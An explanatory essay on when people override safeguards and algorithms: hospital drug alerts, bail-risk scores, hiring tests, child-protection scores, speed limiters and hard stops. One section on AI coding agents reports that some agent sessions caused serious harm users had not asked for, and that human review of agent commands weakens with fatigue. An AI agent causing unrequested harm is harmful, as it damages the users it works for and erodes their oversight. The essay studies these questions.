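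*Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) compared overrides in three types of intensive care unit at Brigham and Women's during the same three months before and after the software change. The number of overridden alerts rose from 1,030 to 5,535, although the number of beds barely changed. The override rate for interaction alerts rose from 72.9% to 97.0%.

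Their figures imply that doctors saw about 450 interaction alerts under the old system and about 4,700 under the new one, but accepted similar numbers, roughly 120 and 140. The override rate could therefore be higher mainly because the new system added thousands of alerts nobody needed. The hospital had spent years removing unhelpful alerts from the old system, which also blocked the most dangerous combinations outright. But the researchers point out that doctors also overrode more of the alerts about QT prolongation, which should have been about equally useful in both systems. That is a sign of fatigue, though the new system also showed the alerts at a less convenient moment.

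They then looked for adverse events after overrides of alerts that the new system labeled "contraindicated". In 43 cases the patient had received both drugs, and none had an adverse event. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* reports that later, in 2017 and 2018, doctors at the same hospital overrode all 42,195 alerts about kidney function and drug doses or choices. Reviewers judged 12.5% of the "dose change" alerts and 29.6% of the "avoid medication" alerts appropriate, which suggests that several thousand deserved attention. They found five adverse drug events, four of them after inappropriate overrides. When everyone overrides every alert, harm-weighted use is zero regardless of which doctors are careful.

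#### How extra alerts weaken the important ones

*Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* examines a trial in which electronic prompts to cut back on medicines had no effect. Each additional alert during a visit was associated with roughly half the odds that the clinician would act. For illustration, if a clinician would heed an important alert half the time when it appeared alone, one extra alert would reduce that to about 32%, and two to about 18%. Two trivial warnings would then remove more than half the benefit of the important one.

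The real effect may be smaller, because visits with many alerts differ from visits with few. A patient on ten medicines triggers more warnings and may also have fewer alternatives. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate with a Minimally Interruptive Clinical Decision* reports that, over 18 months, override rates rose more among doctors who received more alerts. That fits fatigue better than a fixed difference between doctors, but the kinds of alert they saw may also have changed.

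Fatigue can produce selective override even if all doctors are equally careful. Patients who take many drugs are often at higher risk, and they also trigger the most alerts. If each additional alert makes doctors less attentive, alerts will protect these patients least. The emergency department in Seoul did not show this pattern by severity of illness on arrival, but that is a different measure from the number of drugs a patient takes.

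Habit cannot explain every override. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, before they could prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. These doctors had just discussed the danger with a pharmacist, so they had not dismissed the alert without reading it. Some may have been stubborn, but others presumably judged that the patient needed both drugs.

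### Alerts from machine-learning models

The alerts in these studies follow fixed rules, such as a maximum dose or a list of dangerous drug pairs. Machine-learning models are trained on past patients' records to estimate, for example, a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The figures for rule-based alerts, including the 81.6% of overrides that were appropriate and the sixfold difference in harm, should not be applied to these models without separate evidence.

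Fatigue could affect both kinds of alert, because it depends on how often warnings deserve attention, not on how the software produces them. Park and colleagues suggest using machine learning to take more account of each patient's condition, which could reduce irrelevant warnings and give doctors less reason to dismiss alerts by habit. However, a doctor can check a patient's allergy history in seconds, whereas a risk score based on dozens of measurements may be much harder to confirm or dispute.

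Judging the overrides would also be harder. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert may already have started treatment, so the log would record an override even though the patient was getting the right care. A patient who gets antibiotics early because of an alert may never become seriously ill, which can make a useful warning look like a false alarm.

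## Judges, caseworkers and other professionals who overrule algorithms

Bail judges' overrides are harder to assess than doctors', because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around this problem to compare 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city with the algorithm that advised them. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better.

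### How the judges used the algorithm

The algorithm assigns points for facts such as a defendant's age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, then converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for defendants who score 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. The report that judges receive also includes information the algorithm does not use, such as a description of the charge, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes. The law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

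The study covers 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. Because the algorithm recommended release much more often, slightly more than half of the overrides detained someone it had recommended releasing. Unlike a driver who switches off a speed limiter, a judge who overrides the algorithm may be trying to add protection.

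### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

A judge may override because she wants to release more or fewer people than the algorithm's designers did, even if she agrees with it about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

ΔM = M_judge − M_algorithm

M_judge is the misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released. M_algorithm is what that rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. A positive ΔM means the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

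M_algorithm is hard to measure because it includes people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 98%, if none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, to zero, if all of them would have.

The researchers narrowed this range by using the fact that judges work rotating shifts, which makes it close to random which judge a defendant gets. If one judge released every defendant with a score below some cutoff, her cases would show the misconduct rate for that whole group. The rate would apply to the other judges too, because they see similar defendants. Few judges release everyone in such a group, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those she released. They drew a line through the points and read off the misconduct rate at a release rate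 of 100%, then repeated this for a range of cutoffs.

By this method, the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. It was 15.9% among the 83% of defendants they did release. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, so the judges were detaining safer people than they released. That estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be as high as about 20%. The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%.

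The comparison with the algorithm is more precise. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher, plus or minus about one point, than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. That amounts to roughly 300 extra offences a year. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be between 78% and nearly 100%. That share hardly changed when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, or weighted each offence by its cost to society. A more sophisticated machine-learning model would have beaten 95% of the judges.

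These figures measure how much overriding worsened outcomes. They don't show whether judges did better with an algorithm than without one, because the city had used such algorithms since the mid-2000s and the study covers no earlier period. Judges paid attention to the advice, since release rates fell by about 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detain. Some of the algorithm's benefit may therefore have survived the overrides.

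### Whether frequent overriders do worst

Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant link between how often a judge overrode the algorithm and how well she did. With 62 judges and noisy estimates for each, they could have missed a moderate link. The override rate might also be a poor measure of a judge's skill, because a judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but wants to detain more people will override often and still have a ΔM of zero.

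To see what separated the judges, the researchers divided them into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and all the others. Misconduct was 3.5 percentage points higher than under the algorithm in the first group and 1.5 points lower in the second. For the average difference to be 2.4 points higher, the second group must have handled about a fifth of the cases. That group therefore probably includes some judges who did no better than the algorithm.

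Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, sex, race, political affiliation, a law degree and work as a prosecutor made no significant difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that was the only significant result among eight characteristics. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time.

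The groups seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm lacks. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm uses. The better judges outperformed their model, so the other information they considered helped them. The worse judges did worse than their model. They were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or who had an out-of-state address, although neither is a strong predictor of risk, and more willing to release people with aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct.

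Some judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a judge heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the release rate for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. It fell by 5.6 points among the worse judges and rose by 0.2 among the better ones, though the difference between the groups is just short of statistical significance.

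Compared with the worse judges, the better judges ordered supervision for 13 percentage points more of their defendants and drug or alcohol conditions for 9 points more. The worse judges relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from choosing the right people to release.

The differences between judges lasted, whatever their cause. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after adjusting for statistical noise. A court could therefore learn more about how well a judge overrides from her past results than from her override rate.

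#### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found that managers who often overruled a job test had worse results. The study covered 15 firms that introduced the test for low-skilled service work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The firms' main problem was turnover, with the median worker leaving after 99 days, several weeks of which were spent in paid training. The researchers therefore judged each hire mainly by how long the person stayed.

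They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. A manager with few green applicants has fewer chances to make exceptions, so they divided the count by the largest number possible in that pool:

exception rate = [Y × g + R × (g + y)] / maximum possible

Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants passed over. The average was 22%, and the standard deviation between managers was about 10 percentage points.

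Among 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, or roughly six days for the median worker. This comparison is between managers at the same location with similar applicant pools. The exception rate depends only on whom a manager chose for a given number of jobs, while the judges' override rate also includes disagreements about how many people to accept. That may be why frequent overrides predicted poor results here but not in court.

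The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which let the researchers estimate its effect on how long people stayed. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, by only about 9% at one standard deviation above the average, and by about 45% at one standard deviation below. If the trend is linear, the gain would disappear at about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. This is among the most direct evidence that overriding can erase most of an algorithm's benefit, although locations with many exceptions may differ in other ways that make the test less useful there.

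Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because every green applicant had turned the job down. The result held when they looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. They also followed applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer, than the reds chosen ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, but that estimate is imprecise. Managers who made many exceptions did not seem to be trading long service for productivity, since their hires produced no more per hour.

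The exceptions probably account for only part of the 6%. In a pool with only green and yellow applicants, a manager with an exception rate ten points higher fills very roughly one job in eight with a yellow instead of a green. Among workers who have left, yellows stayed about 10% less time than greens, so these hires would shorten the average stay by a little over 1%. Even if the manager hired reds instead of yellows, the average stay would be only about 3% shorter. Managers who make many exceptions may therefore also be worse at choosing between applicants of the same colour. If so, banning exceptions would recover only part of the loss.

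### Where discretion helped

The best evidence that professionals can add to an algorithm comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a randomised trial with teams of child protection workers in a Colorado county. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a team of about five decides whether to send an investigator, which it does for about 30% of reports. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicts how likely the authorities are to take the child into foster care within two years. It is based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and doesn't use the new allegation.

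The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The researchers tracked the children through statewide hospital records. Hospital visits for injuries were 21% lower in the group with scores, although the margin of error runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An index of six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The trial gives reasonable evidence of a benefit but only a rough idea of its size.

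The workers achieved this by choosing better which children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm later. The improvement did not come from obeying the score, because workers who saw it investigated no more families overall and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores than workers without the tool were.

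Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the current report. The teams' notes support this. When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a concern was new. The benefit was also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. A high score can be accurate without being a reason to investigate, since many of the children with the highest scores already had an open case or a recent investigation.

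The researchers simulated a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, to test whether the algorithm would have done better alone. For children whom workers had investigated but the rule would have left out, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the rule. For children whom only the rule would have selected, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped. Under realistic assumptions, workers with the score did better than the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The simulation gives no good reason to take the decision away from the workers, though it doesn't prove that their discretion improved on the algorithm.

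The findings of the trial and the bail study are compatible, partly because the studies made different comparisons. The trial compared people who had an algorithm with people who had none, while the bail study compared people who could override an algorithm with the algorithm alone. The child protection tool also made no recommendation, so a worker who set aside a high score was not strictly overriding it. In addition, the workers had heard an allegation that the algorithm did not use, and they discussed it as a group. A bail judge usually decides alone, from a report that contains most of what the algorithm uses.

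#### College advisers

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of extra knowledge in the Georgia State University advising trial. The university assigned 520 students to specially trained advisers with software that flagged at-risk students, and 517 to ordinary advising. The first group's average grade was 0.16 points higher after four years, and its graduation rate was 7% higher after six. But Georgia State was the only one of the trial's eleven institutions with a significant benefit.

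The advisers recorded 5,269 meetings and chose from a list of 20 actions to describe what they had done, such as correcting a student's schedule or sending the student to a careers counsellor. The researchers tested whether each action was linked to later grades or chances of staying enrolled among students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm. There should be a link if advisers were using what they had learned in conversation to help the right students. The researchers found a link for five of the actions, whereas chance would produce about one if they had tested all 20 once.

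The estimate that two thirds of interventions were plausibly well targeted rests on this test, which Schechtman and colleagues describe as necessary but not sufficient. The link would still appear if advisers could sense which students were about to drop out but gave them advice that did nothing. The researchers also lacked the risk scores the advisers had seen, so they used the students' background data instead. They did find, from reading the advisers' comments, that advisers knew about money troubles and personal circumstances that the software could not have taken into account. But the advisers were mostly adding help to the software's warnings, so the study offers little evidence about what happens when someone rejects a warning.

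#### Noticing when the algorithm is wrong

Extra knowledge is most useful if people override the algorithm when it is wrong. In a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), child welfare workers overrode a risk score more often when the score shown on the screen was wrong. But in the experiment by Sele and Chugunova mentioned earlier, people who monitored an algorithm intervened least on its least accurate recommendations.

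One possible explanation is that the child welfare workers had other information to check the score against. A worker who has heard a caller describe a child's injuries may doubt a score of 2, but someone who knows little beyond the algorithm's answer has no particular reason to doubt it, even when it is badly wrong.

### Developers who stop approving an AI agent's every step

Software developers who use AI coding agents face a similar choice many times a day. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, writes and runs programs on a developer's computer. Originally, it asked permission before each action by default, but developers could switch these requests off and let it work unsupervised. If people who relax safeguards are generally careless or inexperienced, beginners might be expected to switch the requests off most often.

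Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the opposite. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with about 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from start to stop.) Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct a mistake.

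Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Interruptions may have increased partly because developers who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience. Those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the tool more from the start, while doubters gave up.

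Even if experienced users are more skilled, they may relax the safeguard on riskier work. Among companies and developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Complex work isn't always dangerous, and approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Still, this is how competent people could come to use a safeguard on some occasions and not others.

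How much protection developers give up by switching off permission requests depends on how well they review them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline that resembles alert fatigue in hospital doctors. By these figures, a developer who switches the requests off loses about a seventh of the protection that perfect reviewing would give, and less late in a long session. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and people with something to lose might read more carefully.

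In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking for step-by-step approval by default on several of its plans and began using an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic was testing its own product, and users mostly chose which mode to work in, so these percentages also reflect differences between the people and their tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests bypassed, and the comparison gives no separate harm figure for them.

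## How to design an override when risky users are likelier to use it

Suppose 100 drivers have a safeguard that they can switch off. Eighty of them, each with a risk of 1, keep it on. The other 20 switch it off. Fifteen of these have a combined risk of 25, and the remaining five have a combined risk of 35. The safeguard covers 80 of the 140 units of risk, so the population keeps 57% of the potential gain.

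| Who starts using the safeguard again | Rate of use | Share of the potential gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 57% |
| The fifteen moderately risky drivers | 95% | 75% |
| The five riskiest drivers | 85% | 82% |
| Twelve of the fifteen and one of the five | 93% | 76% |

*Illustration with invented numbers.*

Getting one of the five riskiest drivers to use the assistance again improves safety as much as getting four of the other fifteen to do so. A designer who aims for the highest rate of use would mistakenly focus on the fifteen.

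The two groups may also need different measures. Someone who switched a system off because it beeped at the wrong moment may leave it on once the beeping stops, but someone who switched it off to drive at 100 mph probably won't.

### Fewer false alarms and less annoying interfaces

In *ISA Interface Study*, Carsten, Ezenwa and colleagues (2020) compared five designs for intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in a driving simulator at Leeds. Fifteen men and fifteen women drove a 14 km route without ISA and then once with each design, in varying order. To make them feel rushed, the researchers played phone messages, such as one from a delivery driver who was nearly at their house. After each drive, participants rated how annoying the design would be if they were alone and if they had a passenger.

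| Design | What happened at or above the speed limit | Alone | With a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrating pedal | The pedal vibrated until the car slowed down | 22.3 | 23.3 |
| Beeps | Three beeps sounded every five seconds | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| Limiter with vibrating pedal | The car held the limit, and the pedal vibrated if the driver overrode | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Resisting pedal | The pedal pushed back, then eased off at 6% over the limit | 3.2 | −1.5 |
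| Limiter alone | The car held the limit unless the driver pressed the pedal sharply | −3.5 | −13.3 |

*Average annoyance in the study by Carsten and colleagues, from −50 (very pleasant) to 50 (very annoying).*

Drivers preferred the limiter alone, even though it interfered with their speed more than a beep does. Passengers would not notice the limiter, but they would hear beeps and know the driver was speeding.

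The study gives much weaker evidence about safety. No design produced a statistically significant drop in average speed over the whole route. The vibrating pedal, which drivers disliked most when it was used alone, reduced speeds on 30 and 40 mph roads, while the limiter alone had no significant effect on speed on any type of road. Average speed may understate a limiter's effect, because a limiter mainly prevents the fastest driving, and these drivers mostly kept to the limits anyway.

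Carsten and colleagues expect drivers to switch off a system that annoys them, but they could not test this because participants had no off switch. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, commissioned the study. ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Interface Study* (2020) notes that the researchers selected participants without asking how much they tended to speed. We therefore don't know whether habitual speeders would like a quieter limiter, which would beep less but still stop them from speeding.

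A milder system can prevent more harm than a stronger one if people switch it off less. If an irritating system prevents 20% of harm while it is on, but people switch it off in situations that account for half of the expected harm, it prevents only 10% overall. A milder system that prevents 12% does better if everyone leaves it on.

In hospitals, cutting false alarms is more likely to protect the people at highest risk, because patients who take many drugs trigger the most alerts.

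A stricter filter also removes some useful alerts. In the Seoul study described earlier, doctors accepted 13 of 28 relevant alerts, or 46%. If a filter removed most of the irrelevant alerts but also three relevant ones, doctors would have to accept more than 13 of the remaining 25, or 52%, for patients to be better off.

### Persuading drivers to leave it on

*Increasing drivers’ intentions to use Intelligent speed Assistance* (Özkan, Rowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a leaflet and a short animation with 1,029 British drivers whose cars did not have ISA. About half saw these materials, and the others saw a leaflet and video about checking their oil. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to turn ISA on.

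The average was 5.22 among those who saw the ISA materials and 4.49 among those who didn't. A month later the averages were 4.62 and 4.08, so the difference had shrunk from 0.41 to 0.29 standard deviations. The materials had the largest effect on the belief that ISA takes control away from the driver, partly because they pointed out that drivers can override it.

Drivers don't always do what they intend. Özkan and colleagues cite a review of 47 experiments that changed people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations on average and their behaviour by 0.36. If the same ratio held here, an effect of 0.29 on intentions would become about 0.16 on behaviour, raising use from, say, 50% to about 56%. That is worthwhile for a cheap leaflet, but most of the drivers who refuse would still do so.

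The trial found no difference in the effect between men and women or between more and less experienced drivers, but it did not analyse habitual speeders separately. The materials also made no significant difference to how strongly people agreed that ISA would help them avoid fines or that penalty points would make them more likely to use it. Both groups already agreed strongly, so there was little room for the materials to increase agreement.

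If persuasion works equally well on everyone who refuses, the share of the lost gain it recovers equals the share of refusers it converts. In the example, converting 15% of each group of refusers would raise the share of the gain kept from 57% to about 64%. Persuasion recovers less if it works mainly on the fifteen moderately risky drivers.

### Defaults that reset at each start

European cars turn ISA back on at every start. The regulation, as Carsten and colleagues quote it, requires the system to be "in normal operation mode upon each activation of the vehicle master control switch". The European Union defines that switch as the device that turns the car's electronics back on, for example after the driver has parked and left.

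The regulation also requires the car to alert a driver who exceeds the limit, through the accelerator or in some other effective way. Carmakers can choose between sounds, vibrations and a pedal that pushes back, according to *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (October 2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. They can therefore use the kinds of warning that drivers in the Leeds study found most annoying.

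The rule remains in force. The European Commission has committed to evaluating the wider vehicle safety regulation in 2027, according to ETSC (2026). The Slovak newspaper article *Pípanie bola len predohra* (Petrík, 2026) reports that the Commission is considering a new generation of ISA that could reduce engine power, but this is unconfirmed.

A default that resets probably works best on people who would otherwise switch the system off once and forget about it, but a determined speeder can press the button on every trip. The last row of the table at the start of this section shows what might happen if most of the moderately risky drivers resumed using the system but few of the riskiest did. Use would reach 93%, but the population would still lose 24% of the potential gain. The remaining refusers would be about four times as risky as the users, up from three times.

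Drivers use lane systems with menus more than those with simple buttons, which suggests that settings can matter a lot. But a driver whose car misreads a sign on her usual route has to switch ISA off every morning. If this becomes a habit, she may also lose its protection on the rest of the journey, where it works.

A time limit on each override could help. Day, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *The adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance by private motorists*, interviewed 40 British drivers, half of whom had cars that could limit their speed. A few suggested limiting how often or how long drivers could override, and one proposed 30 seconds or a minute. That would usually be long enough to pass a slow vehicle, but a driver who wanted to speed down an empty motorway would have to keep renewing the override. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a limit prevents more harm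 or just leads more people to switch the system off.

### Hard stops

In a trial that began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006, doctors were much less likely to prescribe a dangerous combination of drugs when software blocked it, but four patients missed or waited for treatment they needed. The combination was warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Strom and Schinnar, who ran the trial with colleagues, describe it in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011).

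The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to one of two groups. In the first group, the software blocked orders that would combine the two drugs. A clinician who thought the patient urgently needed the antibiotic could phone the pharmacy or enter in the alert window that the drug was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the second group, pharmacists phoned clinicians to warn them, as usual.

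The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 hard stops. In the other group, it happened after 13.5% of the 148 orders that would have triggered a hard stop. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end. In some of the successes, the clinician may have ordered the drug by phone, which bypassed the computer.

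The four patients were among 52 whose orders triggered the hard stop. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. At the start, the board had been so sure the hard stop would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the other group was ethical.

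Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had reviewed what happened to the patients who received both drugs. If the 44-percentage-point difference applied to patients as well as alerts, the hard stop kept roughly 23 of the 52 patients from receiving both drugs. Its benefits would then outweigh its harms unless a delay was, on average, more than about six times as harmful as receiving both drugs.

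In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, doctors who overrode with good judgement prevented more harm than full compliance would have. Hard stops therefore suit cases where the human is almost never right. According to HCPLive, Strom argued that hard stops "should be used extremely judiciously" and gave the example of prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

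#### The seat belt interlock of 1974

American rules required that 1974 cars not start until the people in front had buckled up. This made drivers so angry that Congress ended the requirement later that year and barred the road safety agency from requiring a reminder buzzer longer than eight seconds. Because of opposition to the strict rule, the agency also lost a milder measure that it might otherwise have kept.

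A forecast for a compulsory safeguard should include the chance that lawmakers will abolish it. Day and colleagues cite an estimate that speed limiters in every car would reduce serious injuries by up to 29% if drivers always used them, and by 12% if drivers used them only when they chose to. The voluntary limiter would prevent more injuries on average if the compulsory one had less than about a 41% chance of avoiding repeal, and repeal would eliminate all of its benefit.

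### What a free override protects

Most of the drivers in the British interviews opposed rules that would reduce their ability to override ISA or switch it off. Most would be happy to buy a car with ISA if they could do both.

Machine error was one reason. One driver said his car read speed limits off the backs of lorries and slowed from 70 mph to 50. Others imagined needing to accelerate away from a lorry that was moving into their lane. Such emergencies may be rare, but a driver who cannot get out of one could die. The simulator study described earlier also found that drivers who could not override overtook less often, but some of their overtaking was more dangerous.

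A few drivers thought ISA would infringe on the freedom of driving, and about a quarter defended their own speeding on clear, quiet roads. Respect for people's choices is a stronger reason to allow an override when the person overriding bears the risk. A driver who speeds through a town also endangers pedestrians, who have no say in whether the limiter is on.

An override can also lead more people to accept the safeguard. Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Promoting Intelligent Speed Assistance to Reduce UK Road Traffic Crashes* (2025) summarises interviews with groups involved in British road policy, who thought any law requiring ISA in new cars would need an override, accurate speed maps and public support. If the alternative is no ISA, a system that drivers can freely override is a gain even if its rate of use is poor.

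But many of the drivers who wanted an override also thought that the people most likely to speed would be the least likely to use ISA properly. Some suggested making ISA compulsory for habitual speeders or offering it to them in place of a penalty.

### Speed limiters for convicted speeders

On 1 July 2026, Virginia became the first American state to put a speed-limiter law for dangerous drivers into full effect. Washington, D.C. and Maryland have passed similar laws, according to WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders*. Virginia judges may order a limiter for people convicted of reckless driving or excessive speeding (Boleman, 2026, *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*). Reports from 2026 describe the order as the judge's choice, although Insurance Journal (2025) had described it as compulsory for reckless drivers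 caught above 100 mph. Drivers with many penalty points can also get a limiter instead of losing their licence.

Under the Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty*, the driver gets a restricted licence, must fit a limiter to every car he owns and may not drive a car without one. He pays the costs unless a court or the commission that runs the programme finds that he can't afford them. Tampering with the limiter is a crime, and the limiter must be able to send its records to the commission within 24 hours. It still allows a few seconds of extra speed for overtaking, according to WTVR's *New Virginia law allows judges to require speed-limiting tech for some drivers* (2026).

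The programme is too new to have results. In late July 2026, the Commission on the Virginia Alcohol Safety Action Program had only just announced that it intended to write the detailed rules (*Notice of Intended Regulatory Action*, 2026).

Court-ordered limiters make sense if courts can identify the right people. In the example, ordering them for two of the five riskiest drivers would raise the share of the safety gain kept from 57% to 67%. That is slightly better than if eight of the fifteen moderately risky drivers stopped using the override, and everyone else keeps theirs.

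Convictions probably identify some of these drivers. WTOP reports that police already knew the 19-year-old who hit a Maryland police officer while driving at 162 mph. But many dangerous drivers have clean records, especially if the record counts only crashes. Most of the unbelted drivers in North Carolina, for example, had no accident in four years.

The effect may also end when the court order does. In the British trials, speeding returned almost completely once the researchers turned the limiter off. Those drivers were volunteers, and convicted drivers might be more afraid of another penalty. Still, the nine-month order that Virginia sets for drivers who enter because of penalty points may provide little more than nine months of protection. Some drivers may also speed during the order by borrowing a car without a limiter, which is illegal but hard to detect.

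Comparing drivers' offences before and after an order could overstate the limiter's effect, because people usually receive these orders after an unusually bad period and many would have fewer offences the next year anyway. A fairer comparison would be between drivers whose judges order the device readily and drivers whose judges order it less readily, if chance largely determines which judge hears a case. The bail study used a similar method. Comparing drivers who choose a limiter with those who choose to lose their licence would mix the device's effect with differences between the drivers.

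### Discretion earned by track record

Another option is to give more freedom to people whose overrides have turned out well. The bail study gives some support for this, because about 10% of judges beat the algorithm and the differences between judges persisted. A court could let those judges depart from the algorithm freely and ask others to get a second opinion first.

The difficulty is telling who they are. The 62 judges handled about 610 cases each over three and a half years and released about 510 defendants each. With a misconduct rate of 15.9%, chance alone gives one judge's rate a standard error of

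√(0.159 × 0.841 / 510) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The 95% margin of error is therefore about ±3.2 points. The average judge did only 2.4 points worse than the algorithm, so even several years of cases would often be too few to show whether a particular judge did better or worse.

A court can reduce this problem by moving each judge's result towards the average, depending on how noisy it is. Suppose judges' true results have a standard deviation of 2 points. The weight to give a judge's own record is then

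2² / (2² + 1.6²) ≈ 0.6

A judge who appears 3 points better than average is probably about 1.8 points better. This method reduces the number of judges wrongly rated as exceptional, but it can't make up for missing data. A judge with only 50 cases would get a weight of about 0.13, and a new judge would have no record.

Track records can also be unfair. If hospitals reward good outcomes without adjusting for how ill patients are, doctors may avoid the sickest ones. When a judge detains most defendants, many of her mistakes are hard to see because no one learns what those defendants would have done if released. Defendants may object that their treatment depends on how much freedom their judge has earned to override the tool.

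The override rate is easier to measure, but using it can single out the wrong people. It predicted poor results for the hiring managers but not clearly for the judges. Relying on it would also discourage people from correcting the machine when it is wrong.

Crashes are too rare to judge individual drivers fairly by their crash records. Speeding data would build up much faster, but using them to decide who may override would require monitoring everyone's driving.

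### Logging, review and incentives

Letting people override a system freely but making them account for it later preserves their ability to act in an emergency. The two laws on speed assistance take opposite approaches to this accountability. Virginia requires a convicted driver's records within a day. An annex to the European ISA rules, published by the Council of the EU, generally forbids the system from keeping or sending data about individual speeding incidents.

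The totals that European manufacturers must report show the rate of override use, but not how dangerous the overridden kilometres were. If manufacturers also broke the totals down by speed limit and by how far cars exceeded it, analysts could estimate override use weighted by harm without knowing who was driving.

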